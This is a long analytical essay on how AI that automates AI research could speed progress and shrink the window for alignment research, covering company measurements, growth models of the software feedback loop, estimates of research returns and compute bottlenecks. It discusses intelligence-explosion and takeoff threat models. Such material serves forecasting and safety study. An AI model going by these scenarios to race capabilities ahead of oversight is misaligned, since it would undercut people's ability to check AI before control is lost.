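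METR's May review had found that the company's February report left out the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. This omission made such a delay more likely, because a company that watches only for an AI that can replace its researchers may not notice that the researchers it still employs have become several times as fast.

### Measurements of how much work AI does

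Anthropic and OpenAI have also measured how much of the research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public indicators, covering AI's share of the research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

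To get this figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, adds that none of the measured work was fully autonomous and that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

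By Amdahl's law, handing 26% of the work to AI would make researchers at most 1.35 times as fast if the other 74% didn't speed up. That is far less than doubled progress seems to require. So if METR and Cotra are roughly right, most of the gain has to come from work that people still lead. For researchers to become four times as fast overall, AI would have to make this remaining work about three times as fast. That is possible, since much of it already involves AI, but the index does not measure that speedup. The index also relies on one company's model to judge the importance of the model's own contribution. If the model overrated its contribution in the same way each month, the index would overstate the level but still show the rise.

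OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would have taken a person two to four hours. It also tracked agent use, lines of code, numbers of experiments and its own version of the capability index. Success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

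The unevenness matters because the tasks that still need people limit the overall speedup. Suppose a job consisted half of monitoring and half of this difficult coding, and that every success saved all of the human time. AI would take over 52% of the work, and the job would go about twice as fast as without AI. If the agents then became perfect at monitoring, the job would still go only 2.7 times as fast as without AI, because three-quarters of the coding would need a person.

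Even this is generous, since people lose time on failed attempts and on finding out which ones failed. The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They presumably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, so the success rate for all research tasks of that length is probably lower. As agents improve, researchers will also delegate harder tasks, which could hold the success rate down even as AI contributes more.

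### What the current pace implies for the window

If the window has opened, AI progress is moving through it at about twice the old pace, at least at Anthropic. The three year-equivalents in the earlier example would then take 18 months instead of 36. They would take 12 to 28 months across the range of speedups that METR would not have found surprising, and about 26 months at the estimated 1.4-fold speedup for all developers. These figures assume that the pace stays constant, but METR saw no obvious obstacle to a further rise.

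It is less clear whether the window has opened, because the opening threshold concerns alignment research but METR measured models' general capabilities. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Still, alignment researchers do much of the same engineering as other AI researchers, so a large speed-up in AI research as a whole suggests some speed-up for them too.

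The evidence is weakest for open-ended work, where answers are hard to grade. In one relevant internal test, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This improvement matters because, by Amdahl's law, the tasks still left to people limit the overall speedup, and choosing what to try next is one of them. But a single choice is easier to judge than months of research in a direction that may turn out to be wrong.

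If AI improves faster on well-specified tasks, such as hacking, than on open-ended ones, it could be moving twice as fast as before toward the threshold that closes the alignment research window, while the most useful alignment help arrives more slowly.

Better measurements may not come soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. The internal evidence is also limited, because Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks in its index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A further doubling of the pace might therefore be harder to detect than this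 one, and there would be less time to detect it.

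## How AI that improves AI software can shrink the window to months

The pace of AI progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled, and METR saw no obvious obstacle to a further rise. The main reason to expect a much larger rise is the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI then does more of the research. Under middling assumptions, this loop could produce three years' worth of progress in six to nine months. But the evidence for those assumptions is thin, especially on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

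### One trip round the loop

A company that has fully automated AI research could set a great many copies of its AI to work on improving AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A model uses roughly half a million tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

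The copies propose new algorithms, training data and training methods, test them, and build the ones that work into the next model. That model may do the same research on fewer chips, so the company can run more copies, or it may think faster or better. Either way, the company starts the next round with more research labour without having bought any hardware.

Several things slow the loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts or wait for each other's results, and they have to share the same chips for experiments. The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to offset these effects.

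### The equations of the loop

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned the loop into a small growth model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Apart from constants that only set the units, it consists of three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = nS$$

Here $S$ is the level of AI software, $L$ is research labour, and $C$ is computing power for experiments, which stays constant. $R$ is the research input that labour and computing power produce together, and $a$ and $n$ are constants. The last equation represents the feedback from software to research labour. Doubling the software doubles the labour because AI does all the research, and because Davidson and Houlden count software as doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the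 AI on the same chips.

The exponents represent the constraints on the loop. Suppose software has just doubled. Labour has doubled too, but the chips for experiments have not, so with the median value $\alpha = 0.5$, research input rises by only 41%. Researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, so with $\lambda = 0.6$, this extra input raises the pace by only 23%. Ideas have also become harder to find, so with $\beta = 0.25$, the same input produces 16% less growth than before the doubling. Multiplying 1.23 by 0.84 gives about 1.035, so the pace is 3.5% faster and the next doubling takes about 3.4% less time.

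The general rule comes from the same steps. Dividing the first equation by $S$ and substituting the other two gives a growth rate proportional to $S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$. The time a doubling takes is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so

$$\frac{\text{next doubling time}}{\text{last doubling time}} = 2^{\,\beta-\lambda\alpha} = 2^{\,\lambda\alpha\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

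The product $\lambda\alpha$, the returns to parallel work, is the number of times the pace would double if the workforce doubled overnight. Its median value is 0.3. The ratio $r$, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With the median values, $r$ is 0.3 divided by 0.25, or 1.2.

If $r$ is exactly 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much cumulative effort as the one before, but the company has twice as much labour to supply it, so every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is above 1, labour grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling is quicker than the last. If $r$ is below 1, the difficulty grows faster and the loop slows down, even though AI still does all the research.

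In the growth regimes described earlier, the pace is proportional to $A^p$. Here $p = 1 + \lambda\alpha - \beta$, and the median values give $p = 1.05$, so growth is barely faster than exponential. In the earlier accelerating example, $p$ was 2 and each step took half as long as the last. Most of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's median case therefore comes from the jump in research labour at full automation, and much less from acceleration afterwards.

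### Three year-equivalents, worked by hand

Forethought estimates that before AI sped up AI research, software doubled about every three months, or four times a year. Software supplied half of all AI progress and growing computing power supplied the other half, so matching one year of that combined progress through software alone takes eight doublings, and matching three years takes 24.

Now suppose full automation makes software progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes three-eighths of a month, or about 11 days. If $r$ stays at 1, every doubling takes that long, and 24 doublings take nine months.

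For other values of $r$, each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by the ratio above. With $r = 1.2$ the multiplier is 0.966, and the 24 doublings form a geometric series:

$$0.375 \times \frac{1-0.966^{24}}{1-0.966} \approx 6.2 \text{ months}$$

The table repeats the calculation with $r$ held constant and parallel returns of 0.3.

| Returns to software research ($r$) | Each doubling compared with the last | The 24th doubling takes | Time for three year-equivalents |
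|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 9 months | 68 months |
| 0.9 | 2% longer | 19 days | 12 months |
| 1 | the same | 11 days | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 5 days | 6 months |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 17 hours | 3 months |

With $r$ at 0.6, the loop soon slows down. The last doubling takes three times as long as doublings did before AI began improving the software, because ideas are much harder to find by then and the chips for experiments have stayed the same. The whole run takes nearly the 72 months that software progress alone would have taken at its old pace. In the bottom row, software doubles overnight by the end, which is hard to believe because training a new model takes weeks or months.

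Close to the dividing line, though, $r$ makes less difference than one might expect. The window is 12 months with an $r$ of 0.9 and a little over seven with an $r$ of 1.1. Progress eventually fades in the first case and explodes in the second, but 24 doublings are too few for the two to diverge much. The initial speed-up matters at least as much as $r$, because every time in the table is inversely proportional to it. If full automation made software progress four times as fast instead of eight, all the windows would be twice as long.

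### How Davidson and Houlden chose their numbers

Full automation could mean anything from replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI to replacing each with a million. Davidson and Houlden chose 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They then looked for estimates of how this would affect the pace of progress.

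Five AI researchers, asked for the overall effect, guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and their average implies a tenfold speed-up of software. When they estimated the separate gains, such as fewer bugs and cheaper experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. Interviews for AI 2027 suggested 21-fold, based on researchers' guesses about how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. The model's equations give 15-fold, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by another $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more than extra researchers because it does not cause duplicated work.

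Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than all of these figures, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements. The speed-up is measured against progress from 2020 to 2024, so it includes whatever AI already contributes today. If Cotra is right that doubling the pace of overall progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast, Anthropic has already achieved part of the eightfold gain.

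The estimate of $r$ starts with Epoch AI's measurement of progress in computer vision, the study of how machines recognise images. Training efficiency in that field doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted this figure for the ways full automation would differ.

| Step in the estimate | $r$ after this step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
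| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines to open up new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Only the top row is a direct measurement of returns. Most of the steps multiply the figure, so an error in one carries through to the end. For example, experiments with small models suggest a factor of 1.7 for the gain in capability, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden used 2. A factor of 1.7 would put $r$ at about 1.0, and 2.5 would put it at 1.5. Leaving out the capability gain would put $r$ at about 0.6. It would also double the three-month doubling time, which includes the same factor, so three year-equivalents would take about 22 months. The final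 range for $r$, 0.4 to 3.6, reflects this uncertainty fairly well.

Software also can't improve forever, so the model has a ceiling. A human brain does roughly $10^{24}$ operations in a lifetime of learning. If the AI that automates research takes $10^{28}$ operations to train, it has to become 10,000 times more efficient just to match a person. Davidson and Houlden listed ways to learn more efficiently than the brain, such as more relevant data, algorithms free of biological limits, and AI systems that share what they learn directly. They guessed a factor for each and concluded that software could improve by a factor of $10^6$ to $10^{16}$ after full automation. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold per year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. In the model, $r$ falls to zero in equal steps as software approaches the ceiling.

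This is the weakest of the estimates. Davidson and Houlden call it a massive uncertainty. The largest historical gain Epoch AI could measure with confidence was about a hundredfold over three years, for GPT-2-level models. Physics allows much larger factors than some on Davidson and Houlden's list, but returns could also collapse long before progress approaches any of these limits.

### How likely very fast progress is

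Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, each time with values drawn from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, software improvements alone produced at least three year-equivalents of progress within one year, and in about 40% they did so within four months. In 18% of the runs, they produced at least ten year-equivalents within one year.

It took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and three more to get to o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. The software loop would produce a step as large as either of these, starting from AI that already matches top human researchers at AI research.

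The median run shows why three year-equivalents in a year are likely but ten are not. It starts with $r$ at 1.2 and the ceiling 11 year-equivalents away. After about 15 doublings, $r$ has fallen to 1, and progress begins to slow. The run passes three year-equivalents in just over seven months and makes roughly four in the first year. If $r$ stayed at 1.2 throughout, ten year-equivalents would take just over ten months. The low chance of ten therefore depends heavily on the assumption that $r$ declines steadily towards a ceiling, whose position is mostly guesswork. When Davidson later raised the upper limit of the ceiling by a factor of a million, the chance of ten year-equivalents in a year rose by around ten percentage points, while the chance of three hardly changed.

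The ceiling therefore matters little for a window a few year-equivalents wide. It matters more whether the starting conditions hold. Forethought assumes that nobody pauses to check that the AI is safe or to understand what it has discovered, which biases the forecast towards a faster takeoff. Holding computing power fixed biases it the other way, since companies would presumably keep adding chips. The model also counts training data as software. In the past, developers could draw on a huge stock of existing human-written text, but AI systems in the loop would have to produce much of their own data.

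These runs start at full automation, but the window may open before then. In a variant where AI's contribution builds up over five years, the chance of three years' worth of progress in one year was almost unchanged, at 59%. The chance of ten years' worth rose to 32%, but Davidson and Houlden attribute this to the higher $r$ and more distant ceiling they used for the earlier starting point.

### What the data say about r

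In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that $r$ could be above 1. For several kinds of AI software, they compared how fast efficiency had doubled with how fast research effort had grown. Their estimates of $r$ lay between 1 and 4, and they argued that progress could plausibly accelerate after full automation even with no new chips. The later model uses much of this reasoning and adds the initial speed-up and the ceiling, which determine how fast and how far progress accelerates.

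Other estimates come from Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied computer chess in 2024, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, who studied three areas of AI in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares most of these estimates and adds a new one based mainly on the cost of running language models.

| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
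|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. The estimates also share some data and authors, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

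Progress can accelerate at very different rates for the same $r$. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get an $r$ of about 1.4, then model a scenario that starts at today's pace, with no initial jump from full automation. Training efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. With Davidson and Houlden's parallel returns and the same $r$, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last, and progress would take about 40 doublings to become ten times as fast, instead of nine.

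The disagreement is over how much progress speeds up when more workers work in parallel. Doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast in the run by Chan and colleagues, but only 1.23 times as fast in the Davidson–Houlden model. The higher figure leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments and is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The tenfold acceleration in a year and a half is best read as an illustration of what happens if nothing slows progress.

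Ho and Whitfill themselves put little trust in estimates of this kind. Calculating $r$ requires data on how much research went in and how much the software improved, and they think the data on both are poor. They measured research effort on language models by counting publications on natural language processing. This misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which researchers developed for computer vision and which modern language models depend on. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research. They also had only an average rate of software improvement over the whole period, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

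These errors bias $r$ in different directions. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise $r$, while accounting for the shortage of computing power would lower it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI companies stopped adding chips, their estimates of $r$ would fall by about two-thirds, and all of the central ones would drop below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate by only a quarter for the same reason. If they had reduced it by two-thirds, their median would be about 0.5. The size of this adjustment can therefore determine whether the loop speeds up at all.

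Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the growth model applies. Economists designed it for whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but full automation would multiply research inputs by hundreds at once. Taken literally, the model implies that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

To remedy this, they propose experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much each group discovers, testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or measuring how much progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. They admit that tests at the largest scale would need as much computing power as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could do them. Those companies also have the best records of how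 their research responds to more labour and chips. Until the companies share such results, outsiders can't say with confidence whether the returns are above or below 1.

### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

Models that use a single measure of software treat a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of weaker copies. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency.

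Improvements in efficiency and capability cannot substitute for each other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks ever faster, but people still do the rest, and by Amdahl's law their work eventually sets the pace. If only capability improves, AI can take on more kinds of task but has no more chips to run on, so the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour across more tasks. The loop keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above 1, and the lower of the two determines the pace in the long run.

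To estimate the returns on capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for a little under half of that growth. If long tasks are as rare in AI research as they are in METR's test suite, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Every doubling of research effort then shrinks the human share by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the limit that human work places on research about elevenfold, and a doubling would be enough to keep the loop of AI improving AI software accelerating.

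Efficiency passes the test by a much smaller margin than capability. Each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop needs 2 times. That is a return of 1.07, compared with 3.45 for capability. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, efficiency passed in 56% of cases, capability in 85%, and both together in 49%, so looking at either one alone overstates the chance of sustained acceleration.

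The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. A better measurement of how fast the compute needed to run AI falls, at a fixed level of performance, would therefore do more than anything else to settle the question within this model. Anyone who wants to slow the loop could aim to reduce the returns on efficiency by about 6%, which would bring them down to 1 at the central estimate.

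Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The figure also does not measure the chance of a short window, because it concerns whether acceleration lasts indefinitely, and returns slightly above or below 1 make little difference over 24 doublings. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which is perhaps the largest obstacle to the loop. It also leaves out full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks. In the model, an AI with much better research judgement than any human would count only as more efficient.

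Davidson and Houlden measure the window from full automation, but in Tadepalli's model the loop can accelerate while people still do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. The fast part of the window could therefore begin before full automation. Chan and colleagues judge that AI does not yet help enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

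### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast for AI 2027, the loop runs even faster. They used estimates of human research time instead of $r$, and in their median path AI went from matching the best human coders to superintelligence in about a year. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that.

Much of the gap comes from how much each group thinks research ability speeds up progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that superhuman coders would speed up software progress by a factor of 5 and superhuman researchers by a factor of 417. Davidson and Houlden's model, which has 30 fast copies of each existing researcher, gives a median speed-up of 8 and an upper bound of 32. They place their AI closer to the superhuman coder, so the figures conflict less than they seem to. But AI 2027 relies on a second large jump,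 when AI becomes better than the best people at deciding what to research.

That ability, which researchers call research taste, is central to the model that the AI Futures Project used to replace the forecast in December 2025. Taste covers choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, writing code faster helps little because the company is short of computing power for experiments. Better taste still helps because the company gets more out of each experiment. The fastest simulated takeoffs usually happen when taste improves quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This is the same comparison that $r$ describes, but with the quality of researchers in place of their number.

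The new model made Lifland's forecast more cautious than the AI 2027 scenario. With Lifland's settings, it gave a 26% chance that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo considered the model the best of its kind but trusted it less to predict how fast takeoff would be than when it would start.

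The 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding and Davidson and Houlden's 60% measure different things. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task. Getting there from automated coding could take more than three year-equivalents of progress, and AI could cross the threshold that closes the alignment research window before reaching superintelligence.

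In 2026 the group revised the model, with some changes favoring a slower takeoff and others a faster one. The model now includes the training needed to turn better software into a better AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland raised the estimate of how quickly research taste improves, based on early results from a test of it. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that year, added a 25% chance that some sequence of steps missing from the model makes takeoff last at least six months. Takeoff here runs from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

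## How the need for experiments can stretch the window

The software feedback loop gives a company far more research labour, but that labour needs chips to test its ideas. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works. They train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and repeat the test at larger sizes, because a gain in a small model may not carry over to a big one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the final training runs of released models took 10%.

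Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. If full automation gives it 900 times the labour, as Davidson and Houlden assume, it has the equivalent of 900,000 researchers, or one chip for every nine. The AI workers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

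If AI workers can make good progress with far fewer chips each than a human researcher needs, software improves many times faster and the alignment research window may last only months. If each needs as many chips as a human does, most will be waiting for results, and the window may last years.

### How easily labour can replace computing power

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

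$$R = \left[\alpha L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

As in the model of the feedback loop, $R$ is research input, $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing power for experiments. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much labour counts compared with computing power. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

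If $\sigma$ is above 1, labour and chips are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and research input has a ceiling however much labour the company adds. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$, the version in the Davidson–Houlden model. Research input then has no ceiling, though each further worker adds less than the last.

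Take equal weights, keep the chips at 1 and raise labour from 1 to 900. At $\sigma = 1$, research input rises to $\sqrt{900}$, or 30. At $\sigma = 0.5$ both exponents inside the brackets are −1, so

$$R = \frac{1}{0.5/900 + 0.5} \approx 1.998$$

and 900 times the labour yields just under twice the research input. Infinite labour would yield exactly twice. At $\sigma = 0$ research input equals whichever input is scarcer, so it doesn't rise at all. A taxi firm whose 100 cars are on the road day and night is in the same position: it gains nothing by hiring 90,000 more drivers.

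At its old pace, software progress alone would have taken 72 months to cross the earlier gap of three year-equivalents. Davidson and Houlden discount parallel work by raising research input to the power 0.6, so a thirtyfold input makes software progress 7.7 times as fast, close to the eightfold speed-up they settled on. Crossing the gap then takes about nine months, which is the length of the window.

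| $\sigma$ | Research input with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Pace of software progress | Time for three year-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 times | None | 7.7 times | 9 months |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 512 times | 5.3 times | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times | 3.5 times | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times | 2.5 times | 29 months |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 48 months |
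| 0 | No change | No change | No change | 72 months |

The table assumes that the pace stays constant after the initial jump, which is about right for the top row but greatly overstates the pace in the bottom ones. At $\sigma = 1$ the AI workforce keeps growing as software improves, which roughly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At $\sigma = 0.5$ research input has already reached its ceiling, so more workers add nothing. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling of software would then take 19% longer than the last, and crossing the same gap would take about 55 years.

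Companies would not keep the same chips for 55 years, so with a low $\sigma$, the length of the window depends mostly on how fast they add hardware. If $\sigma$ were 0 and chips kept accumulating at their old rate, three year-equivalents would take about three years, the same as without AI.

The length of the window also depends on the weights given to labour and computing power. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that computing power makes up between 59% and 75% of research spending at OpenAI. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its importance, so they give computing power a weight of about two-thirds. With that weight, 900 times the labour raises research input less than tenfold even at $\sigma = 1$, and the window is about 18 months instead of nine. Raising the weight from a half to two-thirds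 stretches the window nearly as much as lowering $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.8.

### Estimates from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure $\sigma$ at leading AI companies. It uses the fact that computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. If the relative price of computing power falls by 1% and the company uses 2% more of it per employee, $\sigma$ is 2. If the company barely changes the ratio, $\sigma$ is near 0.

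The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, the computing power of training runs from Epoch AI, and the price of computing power from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They took wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years from financial statements, and the remaining wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

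In the baseline version, $\sigma$ was estimated at 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes. If the two have equal weights, 900 times the labour would raise research input about 300-fold, and AI would cross three year-equivalents in a little over two months.

The second version accounts for the possibility that experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. A test that was informative for GPT-2 may be of little use for a model trained with thousands of times as much computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. With this change, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which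 extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so quickly. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If computing power is priced per calculation, they spent more on it as it got cheaper, so they can probably use it in place of other things. If it is priced per frontier-sized experiment, they spent more as it got more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

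Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The baseline rests on better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. Doing so changed it completely, which counts against the baseline but does not show that the alternative is right.

They also repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Version of the data | $\sigma$ with computing power as the input | $\sigma$ with frontier experiments as the input |
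|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates how robust the baseline is. When compute prices are calculated differently, the baseline estimate falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. One good reason to recalculate the prices is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. The effective price of compute has therefore fallen even faster than rental rates, so a given shift towards compute is weaker evidence that it can replace labour. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above 1, but its margin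 of error includes values well below 1.

The largest weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went to research. A press report put OpenAI's research spending at one-third of its training spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much as final training runs. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts as training. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be biased. The problem is worse for the second estimate, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure the effect of that number.

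If $\sigma$ is below 1, their equations allow explosive growth from software alone only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion by themselves. They find this fairly implausible. However, this result describes the long run, while the window covers a limited stretch of progress. At $\sigma = 0.89$, the ceiling on research input is around 300 times today's level, so AI could cross three year-equivalents in about 14 months and reach the ceiling only much later.

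### Whether the estimates from other industries apply

Before Whitfill and Wu, the compute objection rested largely on evidence from manufacturing. Epoch AI cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that $\sigma$ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with a $\sigma$ of about 0.7 and equal weights, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates of $\sigma$ range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

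Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher $\sigma$ in AI research. The factory studies usually compare workplaces where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, but the software loop would change that ratio by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AI workers that think quickly might reorganise their research within weeks. Also, when factories hire more people, the new workers don't think faster or have better ideas than the existing ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best one. If they are right, $\sigma$ must be higher than 0.7, because a sixfold gain is already above the ceiling for that value.

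These arguments are good reasons to distrust the factory figures, but most of them don't supply better figures. Forethought bases its own range for $\sigma$, about 0.83 to 1, mainly on the judgement that a limit below ten times today's pace is implausible and a limit below 30 times is doubtful. A sceptic can accept a lower limit. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson described an extreme sceptical view on which no amount of labour could do more than double or triple the pace.

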